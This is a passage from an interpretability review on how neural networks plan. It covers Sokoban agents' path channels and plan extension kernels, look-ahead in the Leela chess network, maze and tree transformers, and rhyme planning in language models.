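Box edits seemed to fail mostly when the new direction would have left the box stuck, for example against a wall it later had to leave. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore added the best-case figure, for which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end.

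But having three chances would raise the score even if dead ends played no role. Three independent attempts at 49.3% would succeed at least once in 87% of cases, slightly more than the measured 82.5%. For the agent's direction, the same calculation gives 20%, compared with a measured 21%. The best-case figures therefore don't show that dead ends explain the failures. Comparing edits that lead to dead ends with edits that don't would be a better test.

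The effects of an edit usually didn't last. In an almost empty level, the agent followed edited box arrows for four steps. When the edits stopped, it abandoned the edited route and took a shorter one. The network evidently keeps revising its plan based on the board, so a single edit soon disappears if a better plan is available.

### Why edits to the agent's path gave such different results

Edits to the agent's path succeeded in 90 to 99% of cases in one study and in 7% in the other. The difference is partly due to the levels. In the handcrafted levels, the agent can reach the same boxes by two paths, and either leads to a solution. On a hard level, the next push largely determines where the agent has to walk. If the plan is to push a box right, the agent must get to the box's left side, so an edited arrow that leads elsewhere conflicts with the box's arrow.

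While the agent is pushing, its path adds no information beyond the box's path, because it follows the box. The agent's path can therefore matter only between pushes, and only if more than one path is reasonable. In the doorway puzzle, all six moves except the first are pushes.

The edits also differed. Bush and colleagues wrote "never" on the whole short path at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed a single square. In the earlier result, leaving out the "never" part hurt edits to agent paths most, which suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

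Taufeeque and colleagues also tested toy levels, and the results support this explanation. In one level, a single box stands next to a target, and the agent can reach the box by two equally good paths. The unedited agent took three steps to the right, went back and then took the left path. After an edit to its direction on the first step, the agent kept to the chosen path. So these edits also work in the second network, as long as the choice of path doesn't affect the boxes.

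It is hard to say how much each difference contributes. The two networks had different inputs and training times, and the agent labels differ slightly because Taufeeque and colleagues used the direction in which the agent leaves a square. Bush and colleagues tested their probes on ordinary levels and used handcrafted levels only for the edits, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe the probes as tested on toy levels. Both groups reach the same main conclusion, that the box routes come first and the agent's path fits around them.

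### Pacing

If thinking steps help, an agent might do better in normal play by making extra moves that give it time to think. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walks in a cycle back to its starting square without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with each step. They counted 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps.

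Cycles tend to start when the plan is poor. On hard levels, the F1 score of the box arrows was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same time step in other episodes. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise.

Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced individual cycles with as many thinking steps as each cycle had taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, so the cycles had done little beyond taking up time. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents stood still, while the total time they spent on cycles and standing still hardly changed.

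Extra thinking time mainly prevents premature pushes. Six thinking steps raised the agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. On the levels it solved only with these steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without them. In one such level, it moved one box aside, then pushed a second to its target and cut off a third on the way. With thinking steps, it pushed the second box first, and all the others could still get through. But in another level the agent took a less efficient route after thinking, and the overall success rate dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

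Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the pacing deliberate. Their experiments make it very likely that pacing gives the network more time to compute and that training encourages it, but they are weaker evidence that the network represents what it is doing. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. A simpler account is that the network outputs moves that touch no box while its planned box routes are incomplete, and that training preserved this behavior because a wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

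### Objects, affordances and subgoals in the same network

The arrows belong to squares rather than to boxes. In the doorway puzzle, five squares each hold the label "a box will leave here to the right", but the labels don't identify it as the same box each time. The probes and edits show a plan organised by place, though the network may track individual boxes in some other way.

There is almost no evidence about affordances. Taufeeque and colleagues mention a probe for the directions in which a box could be pushed and report an accuracy of about 30%, with no baseline. If that figure is sound, planned pushes are much easier to decode than possible ones. A network that plays well may not need to store every possible push, but it would have to rule out impossible ones while forming its routes.

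Probes could partly decode the agent's subgoals, meaning which box it would push next and which target it would fill, but editing either subgoal rarely changed the agent's action. The order in which the agent pushes the boxes may be a by-product of its routes, or the probes may have found a copy of the information that the network doesn't use.

The agent's board-shaped memory can also be used to solve some levels larger than the training task required. The final network works only on 10×10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes for the next action and a simple rule for combining their outputs across squares. With its other layers unchanged, the agent then solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than 10 squares in both height and width, including one of 13×17. On zigzag levels designed as a stress test, it succeeded up to 15×15 but failed on anything larger, however many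 thinking steps it had.

### Other agents and a second game

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated part of the work on two other networks. In DRC(1,1), the box probe reached an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels and was noticeably worse at predicting distant moves. This smaller agent also improves its plan during thinking steps. It also paces at the start of levels, and thinking steps removed about 60% of its cycles.

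The ResNet has no memory, so it can't use thinking steps and its plan doesn't improve during an episode. Even so, a probe on all its layers reached an F1 of 84.5% on medium levels and predicted moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. A probe on the best single layer reached an F1 of only 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. A long, readable plan therefore requires neither memory nor repeated ticks, although the ResNet solved only 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues call the ResNet's plan causal in their introduction, but they report only probe scores for it and no edits.

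Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet and in DRC agents with nine layers and one tick or one layer and nine ticks. They studied a DRC agent in Mini PacMan too, where the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it, but they call their probing of that agent preliminary. Sokoban and Mini PacMan are both played on a grid where each square's future depends mostly on its neighbours, which suits a network with a memory for every square. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

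## The planning mechanism in the Sokoban agent's weights

Probes and edits show that a DRC agent holds a plan and acts on it, but they don't show how the network builds the plan. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of the DRC(3,3) network from the 2024 probing study in *Interpreting learned search* (later published as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The weights are the same on every level, so a mechanism found in them should also operate on untested levels.

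### A channel for each direction

Each of the 32 numbers that a layer stores per square, taken across the whole board, forms a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by hand and sorted them by what they encode:

| Group | Channels | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave a square |
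| Combined path | 29 | Mixtures of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. If a box-down channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will later push a box down from that square. Single channels therefore contain much of the information shown as arrows in the earlier probe results. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues had also tried sparse autoencoders on this network, and found no interpretable feature that a single channel didn't already contain.

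One reason for having several channels per direction is that routes can cross. Suppose one box has to pass a square moving right, and a second box has to pass the same square later moving down. "Right" is active in a short-term channel, which covers roughly the next 10 moves. "Down" is stored in a long-term channel, which covers moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. While "right" is active, it keeps "down" out of the short-term channels. Once the first box has moved on, "down" moves into them. The network can therefore store two visits to one square, which the earlier probes' labels couldn't represent.

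The channel labels are only approximate. A weighted sum of the current board and the agent's future moves predicted the box channels with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.21 for the current board alone. For the combined channels, which make up almost half of the path channels, the correlation was 0.48. Taufeeque and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because a weighted sum can't capture rejected routes or gradual changes in activation.

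### How a path grows

A kernel is a small block of weights through which one channel influences another. The encoder's kernels read the picture of the board and start short path segments at the agent, the boxes and the targets. Plan extension kernels, which connect the path channels, then lengthen these segments one square at a time. If we leave out the gates, the layers and two of the four directions, the update of a box-down channel $D$ is roughly

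$$D'(r,c) = v\,D(r,c) + s\,[D(r-1,c)+D(r+1,c)] + t\,[R(r,c-1)+R(r+1,c)] - u\,R(r,c) - k\,O(r,c).$$

Here $r$ is the row, counted from the top, $c$ is the column and $R$ is the box-right channel. The first term keeps part of the old value.

The terms with $s$ extend a path in a straight line. A box that arrives from the square above can continue down, which extends the path forwards. A box that leaves this square downwards can continue down from the square below, which extends the path backwards. The terms with $t$ extend a path with a turn, where the box arrives from the left or goes right from the square below. In the trained network, the weights for straight extension are much larger than those for turns.

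The term with $u$ makes the two directions compete at the same square. In the last term, $O$ is 1 where a push down would hit an obstacle and 0 elsewhere, so obstacles produce negative values.

In this level, the player `P` can push the box `B` to the target `T` by two equally long routes, down and then right or right and then down:

```
########
#P.....#
#.B....#
#..##..#
#..##..#
#....T.#
########
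```

The next grids show the box channels, with `v` for "down", `>` for "right" and `+` where both are active. Each segment in them grows by one square per tick, although the real network can extend a path in each of its three layers.

```
 Tick 1     Tick 2     Tick 3     Later
########   ########   ########   ########
#P.....#   #P.....#   #P.....#   #P.....#
#.+....#   #.+>...#   #.+>>v.#   #.v....#
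#..##..#   #.v##v.#   #.v##v.#   #.v##..#
#..##v.#   #..##v.#   #.v##v.#   #.v##..#
#...>T.#   #..>>T.#   #.>>>T.#   #.>>>T.#
########   ########   ########   ########
```

At tick 1, the encoder marks both directions on the box's square and the two squares from which one push would reach the target. At tick 2, the two segments from the box grow forwards by one square, and the two from the target grow backwards by one square. At tick 3, the segments meet at the corners, completing both routes.

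The competition matters at this square because the box can leave it in only one direction. Suppose "down" has a value of 0.52 there and "right" has 0.50, and in each round both channels double their own value and subtract the other's. The values become 0.54 and 0.48, then 0.60 and 0.42, then 0.78 and 0.24. The gap triples each time, and after one more round "right" is negative. The extension kernels carry this negative value along the losing route, which erases the route.

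Taufeeque and colleagues show a level of the same kind, in which a box has two equally good routes. Both routes are visible by the second tick. "Down" wins at the box's square on the sixth tick, and the segments finish growing by the eighth, after the agent has made two moves. "Down" wins because its channel reinforces itself slightly more than the channel for "right" does. When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

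The network derives the agent's path from the chosen box route. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so one kernel copies "down" from a box channel to an agent channel, shifted up by one square. Extension kernels in the agent channels connect the agent to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the arrow on the agent's square and spread it over the whole board, where the final network reads it. After the move, the encoder's response to the new picture cancels the arrow the agent just followed.

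### How dead ends disappear

The extension kernels pass on negative values as well as positive ones, so the weights that build a path can also remove it. If a wall blocks the right-hand column in the level above, the segment going right from the box runs on to the outer wall, which produces a negative value at its end. This value travels back towards the box square by square, and "right" loses the competition at the box.

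Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process in a 20×20 level. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because straight extension is stronger than turning. It later turned and hit a wall. Negative values spread back to the junction and weakened the first branch until the other branch became active and connected to the box. When the researchers changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones, the network drew a route straight through the wall.

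Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to other sources of negative values in short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

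### Removing, editing and strengthening the channels

If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should need what they have stored from earlier steps. To test this, the researchers replaced the contents of a group of channels with what the network computes from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty memory. This preserves the channels' short-term computation but removes anything built up over several steps. On medium-difficulty levels, clearing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains little of this difference, because clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The test measures only reliance on memory, so a channel with little effect may still be essential within a single step, as the next-action channels are.

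The researchers also edited channels according to their labels in 10,000 positions and checked whether the agent changed its action as intended:

| Edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Box probe from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
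| Agent probe from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

The first two scores are unsurprising because these channels sit directly before the output. The score for agent movement is lower because the researchers included positions in which the agent was pushing a box, where its path is redundant with the box's. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes are worse for editing because they also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

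The improvement over the probe is large for agent movement but within the margins of error for box movement. Like the best-case probe figures, these scores are higher because an edit counts as successful if the agent took any of the alternative actions.

#### Scaling the weights

Using knowledge of the mechanism to repair a failure is a more demanding test. The original network solves the 20×20 level with the dead end but fails on the 30×30 and 40×40 versions. Its path activations fade as a route gets longer, and the plan stops growing after 10 to 15 squares. This makes sense for a network trained only on 10×10 boards.

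When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the layers' activations by 1.2, the agent solved the level at sizes up to 40×40. It also solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, while the unmodified network solved them only up to 15×15. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but its appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct.

If each extension passes on 80% of a path's strength, for example, only 11% is left after ten squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 66% after ten squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises the share to 112%, so the activation grows with distance. Similar growth may be why the plan couldn't backtrack out of wrong paths at the higher factor.

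This repair is some of the best evidence for the mechanism, because changing the weights had the effect the explanation predicts. However, scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so the other channels must contribute something the explanation leaves out.

#### Four more networks

The researchers trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. Each network had 28 to 36 channels that predicted future moves accurately, including both short-term and long-term ones. On average, the networks' kernels also extended paths in straight lines in both directions. Most showed competition, in which a direction reinforces itself and weakens the others.

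The regularity appears in averages, but most of the individual kernels that connect box-down channels in the original network don't match the ideal pattern. The researchers also didn't repeat the edits on the four new networks, so the replication shows that the weights are similar, but not that they have the same effects.

In the original network, the competition pattern was complete after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. The 2024 study found that most of the benefit from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million training steps.

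### Part of a transition model

A transition model gives the state that follows each action. The extension kernels contain part of one, because the kernel for "down" links a box's square to the square below, where a push down would move it. A push into a wall produces a negative value, which adds information about affordances. A probe on the activations may miss this information because it is in the weights, which could help explain why the 2024 study's probe for possible pushes had so little success. The network may rule out an impossible push only when a path reaches it.

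The model is incomplete in two ways. The network has no single representation of the next board and extends each box's route separately. A push also requires the agent to get behind the box. Agent channels find paths to boxes, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't explain how an unreachable pushing position would cancel a box's route. In the corridor levels of the previous section, a box on the nearest target blocks the way to another box. To predict this, the network has to combine the effects of one box's route with the requirements of another's, and the kernels described so far don't do that.

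### Does the agent search?

Bush and colleagues conclude that their Sokoban agent plans. They looked at how the agent's routes grew and changed in probe outputs, and described the process as a parallel, bidirectional search that evaluates its plans. This evidence for the form of the search is qualitative.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively reached the opposite conclusion, with low confidence. They found no sign that the network represented several plans at once, or that it gave each plan a value that a search could compare. A probe on the whole board could read the agent's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 97.7%), but the network could compute that estimate by counting the squares on its planned path. Probes on single squares reached an $R^2$ of between 41% and 79%, and their outputs didn't look like values of different plans.

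The same study compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm that examines board positions in order of the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves left. The number of positions A* examined was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the agent needed. This suggests that the agent doesn't search like A*, but it rules out little else. If the network extends all its routes in parallel, its thinking time should depend much more on the length of the routes than on the number of alternatives. The agent did need more thinking steps on levels with longer optimal solutions.

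The analysis of the weights revealed much of what the 2024 study had failed to find. Two routes for one box can be active at the same time, and competition between them then removes one. Pruning makes the choice of route depend on predicted consequences, because a route that would end at a wall loses activation at its start. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a Q-function, since they carry information about good and bad outcomes along a path and determine which action the network selects.

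The activations are least like a value function when two routes both work. A true value function would give the longer route a lower value because of the step penalty, but the activations don't reflect length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its segments meet first. To show this, the researchers set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and started the network with both routes partly drawn, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore chooses between routes by which is completed first, without comparing their lengths. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim only "sort of a value function" in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

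An earlier result from the same line of research shows that such a process can be simple. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that marks dead ends as negative and spreads the mark back to the last junction with another way out. The post calls the network technically a learned optimizer, but notes that its only possible goal is to connect two points.

The Sokoban agent meets most of the 2024 study's definition of search when it chooses a route for a single box. It generates alternatives, rejects those that fail and selects one, though partly by speed instead of value. The evidence is much weaker that it searches over complete solutions, in which the routes of all four boxes have to fit together. In one level in the 2024 study, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target, which comparing complete solutions should prevent. But Bush and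 colleagues saw their agent reassign a box when two routes led to one target, so some mechanism that nobody has found in the weights connects the routes in at least some levels.

The answer also affects Taufeeque and colleagues' claim that their agent settles whether there are mesa-optimizers, or systems that pursue learned goals. They cite the missing step cost as evidence that the agent's goal differs from its training reward, a difference they consider benign. The claim about mesa-optimizers is reasonable if choosing among routes to a target counts as optimisation, but premature if optimisation requires weighing complete plans by how well they serve the system's goal.

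### What the mechanism doesn't explain

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how the network decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change which route the network chooses, for no apparent reason. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only if the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

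The 21 unlabelled channels may explain some of what is still unknown about the agent's planning. Taufeeque and colleagues call them heuristics, and they seem to matter more on difficult levels. They probably act through the short-term path channels by strengthening or weakening a route, but their content is unknown. Networks of other designs, such as transformers, may learn a different algorithm, because they lack the DRC's separate memory for every square.

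## Look-ahead in networks trained on chess, mazes and text

The Sokoban agent builds its plan square by square in a memory laid out like the board, so networks with other designs may do nothing similar. A transformer runs each layer only once per output, and one that takes text as input has no built-in structure resembling a board.

The best-studied chess network falls between the two. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, but information can pass directly from any square to any other.

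### A chess network without its search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It takes one position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. A slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well above most amateurs. The network learned to imitate the results of searches that an earlier version had run. This is amortised planning, so the network's strength doesn't show whether it looks ahead.

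In one test position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. A network could choose the knight move because it represents the rook's later move to h4, or because knight sacrifices near a trapped king often work.

#### Which positions they used

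Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that seemed hardest to solve by rules of thumb. They dropped a puzzle if a much smaller chess network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed.

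#### Removing information from a future square

For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position that differed by one piece. The change had to make Leela's original move bad while hardly affecting the small network's preferences. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position, to test whether Leela's choice depended on the information in those activations.

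In the early layers, the square with the altered piece mattered most, which is unsurprising because the input differs there. In the last layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, also unsurprisingly, because the network reads its output from that square. In the middle layers, the most important square was where the *third* move lands (h4 in the example). Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

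Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions, connect the future move's square to the choice of the present move. For each pair of squares, a head has a weight that sets how much information it copies from one to the other. One head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the weight for that pair to zero, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

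Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they took the heads matching the piece that makes that move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

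#### Reading the third move

The researchers also trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. Given the first move's square $t_1$, it scores every square $y$ by

$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1},$$

where $h$ is a square's activations and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The score depends on how the two squares' activations fit together, as an attention weight does. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. A probe on the small network would have been a more demanding comparison, since it would show how much of the third move a network can represent without being able to solve the puzzle.

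These results show that Leela represents a future action and that its choice of move depends on this representation. The piece heads suggest that the consequences of that action matter too. But the replacements mostly removed information, whereas researchers studying Sokoban wrote a different route into the agent's activations and the agent followed it. That is stronger evidence that they had found a plan. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several.

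### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe could read the seventh move's square more accurately from Leela than from an untrained network, but the accuracy was low. Cruz suggests that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

How much a future square matters depends on where the preceding moves land. In a sequence of moves by the player, the opponent and the player again, the third move's square mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to, as in the knight sacrifice. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when the player recaptured on the opponent's square. Cruz found signs of the same ranking at moves 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, and infers that Leela reuses a mechanism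 at different distances into the future. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues had found was more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more important in the rest.

To test whether Leela looks ahead along alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, to whose first moves Leela gave about equal probability. Disrupting the square of one line's *third* move often made Leela more likely to play the other line's first move. The layer-12 head appeared to carry information from later moves back to earlier ones separately within each line.

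Leela therefore seems to represent two possible futures at once. It is harder to tell whether it compares them, because its move probabilities must add up to one. If moves A and B have equal scores and a disruption lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises from 50% to 73%, although nothing about A has changed. Separate pattern detectors for each line would produce the same result. But scoring each move by its predicted continuation and playing the highest-scoring one is also a simple kind of search. Whether Leela is searching therefore depends on whether its scores come from predicted consequences or from familiar arrangements of pieces, which Cruz says the experiments can't determine.

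#### What the selection leaves open

The puzzle filter is a reasonable way to test whether Leela *can* look ahead, and Jenner and colleagues didn't adjust it to improve their results. But the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game, where many good moves need no calculation. They also don't cover positions that Leela gets wrong, where it might look ahead along a bad line.

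The filter also favored puzzles in which the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually to take a sacrificed piece. These made up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The clearest mechanism in Leela is partly a mechanism for sacrifices, because in the other 17% of selected puzzles the effects were generally much weaker, and the single attention weight mattered less than the other 4,095 in its head combined.

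### Maze maps in networks that read text

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each text lists in random order which neighbouring squares are connected, then gives the start, the target and the shortest path. The network is given no spatial layout, because each square has its own token (a unit of text) and nothing in the tokens indicates that (1,2) is next to (1,3).

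Linear probes could reconstruct almost the whole maze from the activations at a single token, which marks the start of the path. They worked best at layer 2 in the strongest network. The network had gathered connections scattered through the text into one vector, and the maze became easier to decode from that vector at about the same time in training as the network's performance improved.

The paths often ignored the walls, however. The table gives results on mazes with forks:

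| Network and maze | Reaches the target | Crosses no wall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without forks, 6×6 | 94.5% | 37.5% |
| Trained with forks, 6×6 | 99.2% | 84.0% |
| Trained with forks, 7×7 | 98.4% | 29.7% |

The second network, the one with the readable map, had seen densely connected mazes only up to 6×6. On larger ones, its paths almost always ended at the target but usually passed through a wall. It had evidently learned where a path should end more reliably than how to get there.

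Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found that one attention head in the network trained on mazes without forks attends mostly to squares one step away along an open passage. The head comes close to representing an affordance, because it picks out the moves the maze allows from the current square. But they didn't disable the head or edit the map, so although the state can be read from the network, the study doesn't show that the network uses it.

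Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, made such edits to two better networks, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Heads in the first layer copy each connection's two squares to the semicolon that follows it in the text. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features there that stand for individual connections. When they switched on the feature for a connection that the maze didn't have, the network often wrote a path that used it. Removing a connection worked less well, possibly because later layers can still look up its two squares in the text.

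One of the networks failed on text that listed more connections than the examples in its training data. Yet adding a connection by editing its activations worked in 35% of cases, so the network could use an additional connection to find a path even though it couldn't process the longer text.

The edits show that the networks use their maps, just as the edits to Othello-GPT showed that it uses its representation of the board, but not how the networks find a path or whether they represent later steps before writing the first one.

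### Working backwards through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, traced how a small six-layer transformer finds paths through trees. Its input lists the edges of a 16-node tree in random order, then a goal at the end of a branch, then the root. Its output is the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, the network gave the full correct path for 99.7% of unseen trees.

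A smaller tree shows why direction matters:

```
        1
      /   \
     2     3
    / \   / \
   4   5 6   7
```

If the goal is node 6, someone starting at node 1 has to choose between 2 and 3. Tracing the path backward from 6 involves no choices, because every node has only one parent. The path goes from 6 to 3 and then to 1, so the first step should be to 3.

The network also works up the tree from the goal. Its first layer copies the parent in each edge onto the token for the child. A probe for the whole edge at the child's token had an F1 score of 0.11 before that layer and 1.00 after it. The network also copies the goal to the position where it has to write the next node. Each of the remaining five layers can then move one level up the tree by looking up the parent of the last node reached.

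To check this explanation, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that shared the node the head was expected to write. If the explanation was right, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept almost all of its performance.

For longer paths, the network also works backwards from other nodes, stores these partial paths at other tokens and joins them. As a last resort, it checks whether a child of the current node is the end of a branch. In the small tree, for example, a network at node 3 could rule out node 7, which ends a branch but is not the goal. The backward-chaining explanation no longer describes the last two layers well for these longer paths.

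This mechanism resembles the way the Sokoban agent builds routes backwards from a target, but it has a fixed number of steps. A transformer can exceed this limit by writing out its intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one-layer transformers that do this on the same kind of task. To give the path from root to goal, they must first write the path from goal to root, then reverse it.

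Brinkmann and colleagues' network represents future actions and uses them to choose its next step. It doesn't need to compare alternatives, because a tree has only one path to each goal and working backwards from the goal avoids the branches. A task with several routes of different lengths would require the network to compare them.

### A goal without a visible plan

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze, given a picture of the maze. The agent is a convolutional network, so its layers keep the maze's spatial layout, but it has no memory between moves. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. This is a real case of the problem in the earlier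 Sokoban example, where a network learns to push boxes towards the right-hand wall.

About halfway through the maze-solving network, 11 of 128 channels mark the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and looked at squares where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The agent's preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

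Setting a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value also steered the agent. It then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The method worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese steered the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese's location in some other way.

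The edited channels represent the goal's location but no route to it. The agent could pass this location to an unseen planning process, or combine it with rules such as "take the passage that leads towards the cheese". One result favours such rules, because straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would go there even after Mini and colleagues controlled for walking distance. If the agent compared routes by length, its choice should depend only on walking distance. The study therefore shows that the agent represents part of the state, the goal's location, and that this representation influences its actions. It doesn't show that the agent represents future actions or compares alternatives, and successful steering alone is not evidence of either.

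### Rhymes and later words

Pal and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models' activations contain some information about later tokens, even though the models write one token at a time. Jenner and colleagues point out that this work didn't focus on whether the information affects what the model writes next.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used rhyming couplets to test whether a language model plans ahead. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green", though the couplet no longer rhymed.

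The model had represented a future action, the choice of the last word, and picked the words before it to fit. Two candidates for the last word were active at the same time, which a comparison would require. But the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted a whole line for each candidate and judged which was better, because a preference for the more strongly associated word would also explain the result.

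Later tests suggest such planning isn't universal. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues applied causal criteria for planning to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. The model solved the same kind of rhyming task by improvising. On programming problems it switched between planning and improvising, even on similar tasks.

Model size seems to be part of the explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, compares Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, a model has to write "an" rather than "a" because the next word will be "accountant". Larger models did this better, and those that succeeded had features for the upcoming word that caused them to choose the right article. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Choosing an article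 depends on a word only one step away, so success on that test is weak evidence of the longer planning that a Sokoban level requires.

### What language models keep while they plan

A model that carries out a task could represent the whole situation or only what it needs for the next action. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) distinguishes these possibilities with a text task. A row of containers holds objects, and the model must move along the row, picking objects up and putting them down, until everything is where the instructions specify.

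Their framework comes from the theory of state abstraction, which asks when two states can share one description without losing something important. Let $\phi(s)$ be the description of state $s$. Three kinds of description differ in what they keep:

| What $\phi$ keeps | Condition for $\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)$ | Examples from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Every action gives the same reward and leads to the same descriptions with the same probabilities | Which object is in which container |
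| Values | $Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ | Objects within reach, containers still to visit |
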